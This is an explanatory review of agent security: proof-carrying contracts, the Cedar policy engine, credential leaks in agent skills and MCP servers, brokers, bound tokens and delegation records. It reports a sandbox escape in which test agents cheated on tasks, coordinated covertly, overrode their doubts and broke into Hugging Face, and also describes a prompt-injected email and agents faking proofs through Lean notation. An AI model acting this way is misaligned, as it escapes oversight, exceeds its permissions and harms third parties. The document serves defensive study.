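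In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) had already tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic an application receives. Each filter's proof needed checking only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran faster than equivalents that relied on other safety methods. The main difficulty was producing the proofs. Necula doubted that proving finished programs safe would work for programs of realistic size, and suggested compilers that produce a proof as they translate the code.

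### Contracts and the Airlock

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, apply the same division to an agent's tool calls. Their preprint, from October 2026, covers a person who wants to limit their own assistant and a client who hires an agent that another company built and runs. The parties sign a contract in a formal language, which contains:

- clauses that must hold at every moment while the contract is active, such as a budget limit;
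- a goal, whose proof releases the agreed payment;
- the tools the agent may use, each with a model of what can happen during a call;
- a view, which defines how much of the system's state the agent can see;
- conditions that end the contract without success, such as a deadline.

The Airlock is the software that enforces the contract. It runs the agent in a sandbox and holds the money, documents and credentials that the contract covers, so the agent can use them only through the contract's tools. Anyone may host it, because both parties can verify which software the host is running before they sign.

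The agent attaches a proof to each tool call. The Airlock uses the contract to determine what the proof must show, and makes the call only if a proof checker accepts the proof. Otherwise, the call isn't made, and the agent receives an error message and can try another proof or action.

To state the agent's task exactly, let C(s) mean that state s satisfies every clause. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input i that starts in state s can pass through state s′. An agent with view v has to prove that, for every active state s that satisfies C and would look like v to the agent,

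D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′, and C(s′) holds for every such s′.

The proof therefore has to cover every result the tool might return, every fact hidden from the agent, and the period during a call, such as while a payment is on its way. At least one s′ is required because, if the model allowed no results for some input, a claim about "every result" would be trivially true and the call would run with no guarantee about its effects.

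The state can change while the agent looks for a proof. Between calls, the Airlock repeatedly runs its own control step, which waits, corrects a problem or ends the contract. Each request specifies how many control steps its proof allows for and expires after that many.

Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate control with an agent that runs jobs on rented cloud computers. To put numbers on their example, suppose the budget is 100 euros, the jobs cost 12 euros an hour and stopping them takes up to ten minutes. Stopping can cost up to 2 euros, so the clause keeps the bill at or below 98 euros while the jobs run normally. If the control step waits half an hour at a time, the jobs can add 6 euros before the next check, so it may wait only if the bill is 92 euros or less. Otherwise, it must stop the jobs.

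### A trip with a 2,000-euro limit

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three clauses:

- the agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees;
- the passport may go only to the designated consulate;
- every booked hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The ratings come from an expert, here a language model whose prompt both parties fixed at signing. The Airlock holds the passport and a 300-euro escrow to pay the agency, which is separate from the travel budget. The goal is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the escrow back.

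To book hotel h for m euros when the agent has already committed a total of "spent", it has to prove that

rating(h) ≥ 7 and spent + m ≤ 2,000.

Ciliberto and colleagues wrote a sample session in which the agency's agent does not behave well:

| Tool call | Result |
|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere for night 1 at 260 euros | Rejected, because it has no recorded rating |
| Rate Hotel Belvedere | 5 |
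| Rate Hotel Belvedere again | 5, the recorded answer |
| Rate Hotel Aurora | 8 |
| Book Hotel Aurora for night 1 at 900 euros | Booked, since 8 ≥ 7 and 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000 |
| Send the passport to an address from an email | Rejected, because the address is not the consulate's |
| Settle the contract | Rejected, because the visa is still pending |
| Send the passport to the consulate | Sent, and the consulate grants the visa |
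| Settle the contract | 300 euros go to the agency |

The session leaves out the other two nights. At 500 euros each, they would bring the total to 1,900 euros. If the agent chose a 700-euro room for the third night, the total would be 2,100 euros and no valid proof could exist.

The agent tried to book the Belvedere because the hotel pays the agency a commission, and the email with the false address was a prompt injection. The Airlock detected neither the motive nor the injection, but it rejected both calls because the statements the agent had to prove were false. The final payment did not need the family's approval, so they could not withhold the money once the agency had done the work.

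### What the theorems guarantee

The commitment theorem guarantees that every clause holds at every instant from the contract's start until its close, whatever requests and proofs the agent submits. The proof is an induction over calls and control steps, like the one for David and colleagues' monitor, but it also covers the states in the middle of each call.

The completion theorem covers three ways a contract can end, and no contract ends in more than one of them. A contract is void if the conditions for starting it never held, settled if the agent proved the goal, or terminated if a control step detected a reason to end it. If the contract has a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a bank completes the transfer.

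These guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions or competence:

| Assumption | Example from the trip |
|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A flaw in the checker cannot let a 2,100-euro plan through |
| The tool models cover everything that calls can do to the records | A booking adds no more than the requested amount to the recorded total |
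| Control steps start the contract correctly and preserve its clauses | Waiting for the visa commits no money |
| The Airlock's software runs as specified | It books the hotel and amount named in the proof |
| The records describe the world | The hotel charges no more than the recorded amount |
| The clauses are enough to give the intended protection | The family needs no protection that the contract leaves out |
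| The agent has no other way to act | The agency's agent cannot pay a hotel directly |

Ciliberto and colleagues published their definitions and proofs in Lean 4, with explicit assumptions. Lean checks the reasoning, but not how a real hotel or payment company behaves.

The checker needs protection from the agent. Lean lets users define new notation, so an agent might redefine the symbols in a statement so that it just means "true", and then prove that. The paper cites a case in which agents exploited notation this way in a Lean submission system. The Airlock can prevent this by building the statement directly in the internal language of Lean's kernel, where an agent's notation has no effect.

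An operator can also require several checkers to agree. According to slides from Lean (2026), independent kernels have been written in C++, Rust and Lean, and a disagreement between them exposes bugs that one kernel alone would miss. If every checker must accept a proof, the guarantee holds as long as one of them is sound.

### Cedar, a verified policy engine

A policy engine, such as the one in Progent, checks each request against written rules and needs no proof from the agent. Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has machine-checked proofs about how it allows or denies requests.

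A Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by a principal on a resource, often under further conditions. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes a Lean model of the language and seven properties proved about it. For example, Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, a matching "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, and the order of the rules makes no difference.

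Applications run a separate version of Cedar, written in about 15,700 lines of Rust. The developers did not prove that this code matches the Lean model, but they test it daily by giving both versions millions of random policies and requests and comparing the answers. Work on the proofs exposed 4 bugs, and random testing exposed another 21, including 10 disagreements between the Rust code and the model.

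Cedar ignores a rule if evaluating it causes an error, for example because someone misspelt "owner" as "pwner". A faulty "permit" rule then gives nobody access, but a faulty "forbid" rule no longer forbids anything, which would be easy to miss. Cedar's validator checks rules in advance against a description of the data they use. Disselkoen and colleagues proved, as one of the seven properties, that a rule the validator accepts never causes a type error, provided that the requests also fit the description.

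Software can also prove facts about a particular policy. Cedar has a symbolic compiler that turns rules into a formula for a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To compare two policies, the solver searches for a request that one allows and the other denies. If it proves that none exists, the policies agree on every possible request. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, suggests using this after reorganising rules to check that nobody's permissions have changed. The comparison cannot detect a rule that is missing from both versions.

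AWS now offers Cedar as a control for AI agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a trial version in December, and *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each request before it reaches a tool. Customers can write rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them to Cedar.

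AWS explains on its security blog that a gateway with a policy attached blocks everything by default. The check applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so it too needs complete mediation. In June 2026 the service gained support for AWS's content filters, according to Classmethod's *[Update] Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026). Cedar's proofs don't cover what those filters catch or miss.

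### Foresight in rules and in models

Ciliberto and colleagues argue that whoever writes a policy must foresee every situation where a permitted action could cause harm, and may forbid safe actions as a precaution. For example, a cap of 600 euros a night keeps a three-night trip within 2,000 euros, but it also forbids a trip with nights at 900, 500 and 500 euros, which total only 1,900. They prove that their proof requirement accepts every call allowed by any rule that allows only safe calls, given the same tool models and the same view.

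The trip is a weak example of this advantage because a Cedar rule could accept and reject the same bookings as the Airlock. The rule would require a rating of at least 7 and a total of at most 2,000 euros, and the booking software would have to supply the running total with each request. Proofs are more useful when nobody can work out the exact rule in advance, or when no program can decide every case. In those cases, the Airlock can still check a proof about one call, whereas a policy engine would have to reject some safe calls.

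The approach still requires foresight from whoever writes the tool models. The paper points out that it is easy to define a car crash as unsafe and much harder to list every situation in which accelerating, braking or steering would lead to one. But to prove that a turn is safe, an agent needs a model of what other drivers might do. If the model leaves out a possible manoeuvre, the agent can produce a valid proof that a turn is safe and still crash. But if the model allows for every conceivable manoeuvre, the agent may be unable to prove any turn safe.

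To reduce this work, Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules, each with tools, models and proofs for one kind of service. A payment module would record each instruction's spending limit before sending it to the payment company, so that the total already includes charges that arrive late. The proof relies on the company never exceeding the limit. If the company can charge up to 5% more, the module must record 525 euros for a 500-euro payment.

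Using proofs also takes longer than using rules. In tests of Cedar's Rust code, a decision took a median of 10 microseconds, while Ciliberto and colleagues expect an agent to need seconds to prepare a request. An agent under a contract needs a new proof for every call and has to finish it before the request expires, whereas Necula's code producer needed only one proof for a program that might run many times.

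### A correct proof of the wrong contract

The subtitle of *Proof-Carrying Contracts* describes commitments that AI agents "cannot break". Under the seven assumptions, this is true of the formal clauses, but those clauses may differ from what the parties meant. The paper gives the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match.

The travel contract also has gaps that an agent could exploit while supplying a valid proof for every call. In the sample session, the agent books a room while the visa is still pending. The contract provides no tool for cancelling a booking and doesn't require refundable rooms. If the consulate refused the visa, the family would recover the 300-euro escrow but might still owe up to 2,000 euros for a trip they could not take. The formula also doesn't require the three hotels to be in the same city.

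Policies have the same problem. AWS's documentation page *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example rule as letting one employee issue refunds of "$500 or less". The Cedar code beneath it requires the amount to be less than 500, so a correct engine would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the reverse error would allow a payment that the company meant to forbid. The rule also limits each refund separately, so it would permit a hundred refunds of $499.

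Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI agents to draft clauses, explain them in ordinary language and look for results that meet the contract's terms but that the client wouldn't want. For example, an agent might show the family a trip to three different cities before they sign. This could expose many mistakes, but only the family can judge whether a clause expresses what they want.

Even a well-written contract can fail if the records are wrong. If a hotel adds 150 euros in fees to a trip recorded at 1,900 euros, the family pays 2,050 euros even though the recorded total stayed within the limit. A genuine booking confirmation proves only that the hotel sent it, and the hotel might cancel the room an hour later. Meeting the contract's goal ensures that the family has somewhere to sleep only if the hotel keeps its reservations until they expire and the contract checks that they have not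 expired when it pays the agency. The parties can record who is responsible for each of these assumptions, but who pays after a breach is a legal question.

The expert is another weak point, because it makes the guarantee depend on a language model's judgement again. The contract treats the recorded rating as true, so if a hotel words its description to make the model give a poor room an 8, the agent can prove that the booking is allowed. Recording the first answer stops the agent from asking repeatedly until it gets a better one, but it also preserves a bad first answer. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend testing experts on misleading examples and specifying which evidence they receive.

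Data can also leak through the agent's own model. If the model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent reads, even if the Airlock checks every tool call. In the travel contract, the agent never reads the passport's contents, but it reads the emails it downloads. The parties would have to accept the model's host as a recipient or run the model on a machine they control.

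If the agent cannot find a proof, the call does not run, even if it would have been safe. This protects the family from a breach but may leave them without a trip. The bookings in the example need only proofs about simple arithmetic, which Lean can often find automatically. Contracts with more hidden information or more possible outcomes could need much harder proofs, and no general method can settle every statement that a contract might produce.

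### Evidence from practice

Proof-carrying contracts have a published implementation and machine-checked theorems, but no experimental results yet. The travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs, so it doesn't show how often a current model would find the proofs it needs. The design also covers only one agent under one contract, with agents that share resources left to a later paper.

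Cedar has more practical evidence behind it, including the daily tests and a commercial service for agents. AWS's announcements show that customers can use the service but don't report how many harmful calls it blocks or how many legitimate tasks it prevents.

Ciliberto and colleagues say a practical test of their system should measure whether contracts capture the intended task, whether agents find proofs in time, and how much overhead the process adds compared with other safeguards. They add that researchers should report completed tasks alongside violations, because a system could get a perfect safety score by rejecting every call.

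## Credentials and incidents in deployed systems

The Airlock and the Cedar gateway can protect a credential only if the agent has no other way to reach it. In deployed agents, credentials often sit in configuration files, in the code of add-ons or in the text that tools return to the model. Studies report this in 0.26% to 12.4% of the software they examined. The figures differ partly because the studies count different things and check their findings to different degrees.

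### Secrets in skills and tool servers

The most thorough study looks at skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that teach an agent a new kind of task. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random tenth of the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and examined these 17,022 in three stages:

1. Software searched the instructions and code for signs of unsafe credential handling, which left 3,156 candidates.
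2. The researchers ran each candidate in a sandbox with the coding agent Claude Code and fake, individually marked credentials. They ran it three times normally and three times with hostile instructions in the material it read. This left 1,427 skills that did something suspicious.
3. Three reviewers compared what each skill did with what its documentation promised. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills and cleared the other 907, which had sent credentials only where they needed to.

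The 520 skills are 3.1% of the sample. The developer had been careless in 437 of them, and the other 83 were malicious. The first stage alone would have given a figure of 18.5%.

Of the 1,371 faults that careless developers introduced, 1,007 exposed secrets in printed messages, mostly left over from debugging. Only the developer sees a token she prints while testing a script on her own computer, but when an agent runs the script, the runtime passes everything it prints to the model. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and the refresh token that obtains new ones, so anyone who could influence the agent's conversation could ask for them.

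Careless developers wrote credentials directly into the files of 107 skills, some of which also printed secrets. Developers removed most of the credentials after Chen and colleagues reported them, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. Deleting a key from a file doesn't disable it, so the service that issued the key has to revoke it.

Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced how data could flow through the source code of 10,655 MCP servers. In 1,317 of them (12.4%), it found a path by which a credential or personal data could reach a log, an outgoing request or the model. A server can leak data to the model without a network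 request in its own code, because the protocol already carries a tool's results and error messages to the model.

A scan of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry produced a much lower figure. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, searched their code for known patterns of weakness and then checked a sample of the findings by hand. The scanner flagged insecure handling of secrets in 99 servers, but only 16 of the 42 such findings in the sample were real. The corrected rate is therefore

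(99 / 14,353) × (16 / 42) ≈ 0.26%.

For code that might let an outsider run commands, the same correction reduced the rate from 1.06% to 0.18%. One person did all the checking, and the correction doesn't account for anything the scanner missed, so Kraishan treats these rates as lower limits.

The 12.4% and 0.26% figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Yan and colleagues include personal data such as email addresses and count a secret in a local log file as a leak, whereas Kraishan's scanner looks for only three patterns of poor secret handling. Neither study ran the servers. Chen and colleagues confirmed about one in six of their first candidates, which suggests that many paths that look dangerous in source code are not real leaks.

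Security vendors publish larger counts, which are harder to check. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, reports finding 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). According to The Hacker News (2026), GitGuardian found them on public GitHub and verified 2,117 as valid. The others may have expired, been examples, or been of a kind that GitGuardian cannot test. The company also found that 64% of the valid secrets it detected in 2022 still worked four years later.

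Agents also publish strings that look like secrets. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 matches for API-key patterns from 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but a match may be an invented or expired key.

Some tool servers require no credential. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) located 7,973 MCP servers on the open internet and found that 3,233 of them (40.55%) let anyone use their tools. One gave access to more than 5,000 customer records through a service its owner had meant to keep internal, and safer credential storage would not have protected them.

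### How a credential broker works

A credential broker keeps a secret out of everything the agent can read. Suppose that a shop's agent has to refund a customer 40 euros through a payment company:

1. The shop stores its payment key in the broker and gives the agent a placeholder, such as the name PAYMENT_KEY.
2. The agent writes the refund request with the placeholder where the key would go, and passes it to the broker.
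3. The broker checks that the request is going to the payment company and that this agent has permission to make this refund.
4. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request itself, outside the model's context.
5. The broker removes any secrets from the reply and returns the rest to the agent.

If the broker didn't check the destination, an attacker could persuade the agent to address the request to the attacker's server, and the broker would send the key there. The broker has to check the actual host, because a tool's name can stay the same while its address changes. Among 8,900 MCP servers with more than one published version, Kraishan found 370 that had moved to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed a server that its host has changed.

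The broker has to remove any copy of the key from the reply, because some services' error messages repeat part of the request, and that part could include the key. A filter that searches only for the exact key would miss an encoded copy.

### Codex and Claude with 1Password

1Password, which makes a password manager, has built integrations for the agents of two AI laboratories. *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex* (Kromhout van der Meer and Menke, 2026) describes the one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex can set up a project and list the names of its secret variables, but 1Password's server never returns their values. When the finished application runs, it reads them from a file that 1Password makes available without writing the values to disk. Biometric Update's *1Password, Keycard present tools for secure AI agent credential delegation* describes a demonstration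 in which Codex builds an online bookshop with a placeholder for the payment key, and the real key goes into 1Password separately.

A model can still obtain secrets even if the server never returns them. Codex writes the application, which needs the real key, and may also run it. If Codex adds a line that prints the key, by mistake or because of a planted instruction, the model could read the key in the output, as happened with the skills that print their tokens. To prevent this, the developer needs another barrier, such as running the application where Codex cannot read its output.

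OpenAI's *1Password increases engineering productivity 21% with Codex* (2026), a promotional customer story, reports that 1Password's own engineers use an arrangement closer to the five steps above. Codex calls an approved internal tool, and 1Password inserts the credential when the tool acts. As long as Codex cannot change the tool, it cannot add a line that prints the credential.

The integration for Claude lets Anthropic's agent sign in to websites in a browser. 1Password describes the process in its security documentation:

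1. The 1Password app checks the Claude app's digital signature, and the user confirms that the two may work together.
2. For each new agent session, 1Password creates separate cryptographic keys. Every request must prove that it comes from a session with the right keys.
3. Claude states which site it needs to sign in to. 1Password treats this as an unverified claim and shows the user the matching logins. The user approves one, picks another or refuses.
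4. 1Password's browser extension checks that the page belongs to a website saved with that login, then fills in the password and submits the form. Claude stops reading the page while this happens.
5. If the sign-in fails, the extension clears the password from the page before Claude resumes. Claude learns only whether the attempt succeeded.

The extension keeps an approved login encrypted in memory until the task ends, or for nine hours at most. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* states that passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context or Anthropic's systems, and that the user approves each use with a fingerprint or similar check.

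This design depends on the software around the model rather than on the model's good behaviour. The Claude app has to stop reading the page when it should, and 1Password relies on the app to identify its own sessions accurately. An attacker who can already run programs under the user's account can interfere with the process. Both companies are describing their own product, and they give no results from tests against attackers.

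### Three separate claims

When a company says that its agents handle credentials safely, it may be making any of three claims:

- the model never sees the secret;
- a stolen credential is useless elsewhere;
- the agent cannot misuse the access.

A broker by itself secures only the first claim. The key it holds is usually an ordinary one that works for anyone who has it. If that key leaks from the broker, the website or an old configuration file, a thief can use it from any computer. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a preprint on authentication for agents, lists such secrets among four recurring faults in incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials.

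The broker also can't check whether a permitted request is what the user wanted. If a planted email causes the shop's agent to refund the wrong customer, and the shop's rules allow refunds of that size, the broker will attach the key as usual. The agent is then a confused deputy, because it is misusing a credential even though it has never seen it.

1Password lists as an accepted risk that only Anthropic's safeguards govern what Claude does on a site after signing in. An agent that is signed in to a bank may not need the password again to make a payment.

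### Tokens that expire and tokens tied to a key

A short token lifetime limits the damage from theft. If a token lasts for time L and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for L/2 on average and never longer than L. This is much better than keys that still work after four years. But software can make hundreds of requests in 30 seconds, so it also helps to limit the number of uses, as *AgentCap* does with its payment tokens.

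Keycard, a company that manages identities for agents, ties each token to one user's request. Biometric Update reports that each agent receives its own identity when it starts, and that every token expires at the end of the session. When one agent delegates to another, Keycard issues a new token limited to what the next step requires.

To make a stolen token useless immediately, the service can require proof that the sender also holds a particular private key. An internet standard called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) does this with signatures:

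1. The client, which is the software that will use the token, creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The issuer writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. For each request, the client uses its private key to sign a short statement that contains the web address, the type of request, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks that the signature matches the key named in the token and that the statement is recent.

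A thief who copies only the token cannot sign a new statement. Mutual TLS also stops such a thief. When the client opens an encrypted connection, it proves that it holds the private key for its certificate, and the service accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate.

Both methods fail if the private key is in a file next to the token, because a thief can take them together. *Agent Authenticator* therefore proposes tying an agent's credentials to hardware. Prompt injection still works even if nobody can copy the key, because the agent itself makes the harmful request from the right machine and its own runtime signs it.

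| Measure | The model never sees the secret | A stolen credential is useless elsewhere | The agent cannot misuse the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential broker | Yes, if no other route exposes it | No | No |
| Short lifetime | No | Only after it expires | No, but misuse has to end sooner |
| DPoP or mutual TLS | No | Yes, if the thief lacks the private key | No |
| Narrow grant and a monitor | No | No, but a thief can do less with it | Only for actions outside the grant |

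An operator can combine all four only if the service the agent connects to supports it. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, of which 88% needed credentials. In that analysis, 53% used fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for issuing limited tokens that can expire. If a service accepts only a fixed key, the broker has to store one, and the second claim remains false.

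### Budgets that agents overspent

An agent can also misuse its access without an attacker. Companies that host language models usually charge for each token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes, so an agent that keeps repeating a failed step can run up a large bill with a valid key.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected reports of such bills from the public issue trackers of 21 agent frameworks and tools. Each project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, and either offered a cost limit or had a report of overspending in its tracker. Khan searched for terms such as "budget" and "infinite loop", examined 167 candidates and kept 110:

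| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Confirmed overrun that a user reported | 63 |
| Gap that a maintainer acknowledged | 28 |
| Request for a budget feature | 14 |
| Borderline case | 5 |

The largest loss a single user reported was about 2,000 euros. One user of Claude Code spent 235 dollars in four days. The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently built software, but it doesn't show what share of agents overspend, because Khan looked for projects with signs of trouble.

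Khan found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before a user had paid for it. This is partly due to the method, since a user whose spending limit worked would have no reason to report an overrun.

To test the labels, a second person classified the entries without seeing the first set of answers. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

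where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The raters agreed on 89.4% of entries, which gave a kappa of 0.837, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the labels they tested were not the four kinds in the table above. They sorted entries into fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, statements by maintainers and feature requests. Of the 110 entries, 82 carry one of the two bug labels, and Khan separated the 63 confirmed overruns in a further step that this kappa doesn't measure.

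Agreement on the cause of each entry was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.44. The counts below are therefore approximate:

| Type of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats failed steps | 27 |
| The software reports costs wrongly or not at all | 22 |
| The model's input keeps growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplies the cost | 13 |
| The framework has no working limit on total spending | 12 |
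| Several sub-agents spend at the same time | 11 |
| The framework silently drops settings meant for the model's provider | 6 |
| Images or other media inflate the cost | 6 |

Khan also wrote a Rust library that represents a budget as an affine value, so a program cannot spend it twice. He estimates that it could have prevented at most about 12 of the 110 entries, the ones in which the framework had no working limit. This estimate is hypothetical because none of the 21 projects uses Rust.

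The estimate leaves out the 11 entries with simultaneous sub-agents, although the Rust compiler rejects a program in which two sub-agents use the same budget. Adding them would raise the figure to 23, or about a fifth of the catalogue. A correctly locked counter also prevents sub-agents from exceeding a shared budget. In Khan's test, sub-agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs with a carelessly written counter and in none with a locked one.

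An ordinary spending cap would be enough to limit the loss in most of the catalogue's entries, whatever the cause. The cap has to count money rather than steps, because the cost of a step varies widely. In one entry, a single model call used up to 2 million tokens. The cap also has to reserve the highest possible cost before each call, because a cap that adds up costs afterwards allows the call that goes over the limit.

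### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research network and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well several models could attack software, and the sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that was running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

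No outsider had planted instructions. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and some of them kept going for days after they had found the answers, because they wrongly believed that the scoring software required more. On OpenAI's account, a different design assumption failed at each system:

| What the agents reached | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| The internet | A sandbox without internet access cannot get it through an internal service |
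| Each other | Agents working on separate tasks have nowhere to leave messages |
| A customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | An application open to the internet will run only what its owner intended |
| Hugging Face users' accounts | Only the owner of a credential will use it |
| Hugging Face's servers | A machine that processes strangers' files can safely hold production credentials |
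| OpenAI's package service, as administrators | Only the service itself can issue its administrator credentials |

The first failure was in complete mediation. The sandboxes had no internet connection, but they could reach an internal software package service that did. Agents got this service to send requests for them, which made it a confused deputy. After the agents' activity caused the service to break down in early July, OpenAI closed one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the same day the service was rebuilt. The service still had authority that the agents lacked, and they found another way to use it.

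Agents also used the same service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work, because it accepted files from many sandboxes. Isolating each agent from the internet would not have prevented this, because agents could still influence each other through anything that one could write and another could read.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face account credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet. A broker at OpenAI could not have prevented this because OpenAI had never held these credentials. Short lifetimes or tokens tied to a private key could have made them useless.

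Neither measure would have been enough once the agents controlled Hugging Face's own servers. The agents found credentials there for databases, code repositories, cloud services and internal messaging. An intruder who controls a machine can often use its credentials from that machine, even if those credentials would not work anywhere else. Narrower permissions for each server would have limited what the agents could access. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained only limited private data.

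The agents also obtained the key that OpenAI's package service uses to sign its credentials, and used it to forge administrator access. Every system of signed tokens depends on the issuer's signing key staying secret, because a service that checks signatures correctly will accept a forgery made with the real key. The signing key is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. Under the tracing property, that message would have had no effect, because the agent that posted it had no authority over Hugging Face that it could pass on.

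In late May, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and messages between agents, but the people who handled the July outage did not know what those signs meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, an alert about unusual credential use led OpenAI to its own agents.

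The test conditions make it hard to estimate how often ordinary agents would behave like this. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, the task was to attack software, and some of the problems may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during it. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded agents for probing the systems around them. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

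OpenAI has responded with more isolated sandboxes, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power for software that monitors the models' reasoning. The monitoring will miss some attempts, so it can't give a guarantee. Isolation can give one, but only if it covers every service that a sandbox can reach and everything those services can do on an agent's behalf.

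## Signed records of who authorised what

To trace an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, an investigator needs a record of which agent acted and whose authority it used. Many records contain only a person's name, because the agent logged in with that person's credentials.

### Acting as the owner

Suppose Alice gives an agent the same access token that her mail program uses. The agent sends a message, and the mail service adds a line to its log:

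`09:14  alice@example.com  send  to: bob@example.com`

The line would be identical if Alice had sent the message herself, because nothing in the request identifies the agent. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that investigators then can't determine whether the person or the agent was responsible for an unauthorised action. Its members report seeing AI assistants at private equity firms log in to email and document systems this way.

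A credential broker doesn't solve the problem, because the mail service still receives Alice's token. The same problem appears in a dispute between Amazon and Meta, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, partly because it did not identify itself as an agent. Meta replied that customers' credentials are stored where the model never reads them, but that doesn't help Amazon distinguish Muse from a customer. Amazon's terms require agents to include a fixed piece of text in their web requests, which is weak evidence because any program can add or omit it.

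The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity. The identity would depend on facts that a service can verify, such as a signature on the agent's current code and model. Services would check it at every critical operation. An operator could then block one altered agent without blocking its user.

### A token with two names

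*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693), a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a way to swap one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Alice, from delegation, in which the new token identifies Alice and the agent separately.

A delegation exchange has three steps:

1. The agent sends Alice's token and its own token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens.
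2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Alice. Her token can include a "may_act" field that identifies an agent with this permission.
3. The server issues a new token for the service that the agent wants to use.

The new token might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "exp": 1790000000,
  "scope": "mail.read",
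  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "mail-agent-17" }
}
```

The first four fields give the issuer, the intended service, the expiry time and the permission. The outer "sub" field identifies Alice, and "act" identifies the agent acting for her. Issuers usually sign such tokens, so the agent can't change the names without detection. The mail service can log that mail-agent-17 read the mailbox on Alice's behalf.

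The standard permits this record but does not require it. If the agent sends only Alice's token, it can only impersonate her. Even if it also sends its own token, the server's operator decides whether the new token identifies both parties. Jones and colleagues suggest limiting the token's scope and lifetime to reduce abuse, but leave the permissions in each token to local policy.

### Earlier agents in the chain

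If the mail agent passes work to a calendar agent, the server can put one "act" field inside another:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "calendar-agent-4",
    "act": { "sub": "mail-agent-17" }
  }
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the calendar agent, which is making the request, and the inner one identifies the mail agent. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors, such as the mail agent, "informational only". A service that follows the standard must ignore them when deciding whether to grant access, so it can't refuse a request because it distrusts the mail agent. DelegateGuard, by contrast, denies an action if anyone has revoked any grant in the chain.

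An exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Alice revokes the mail agent's token, the calendar agent's token may keep working unless the operator has built a way to pass the revocation on.

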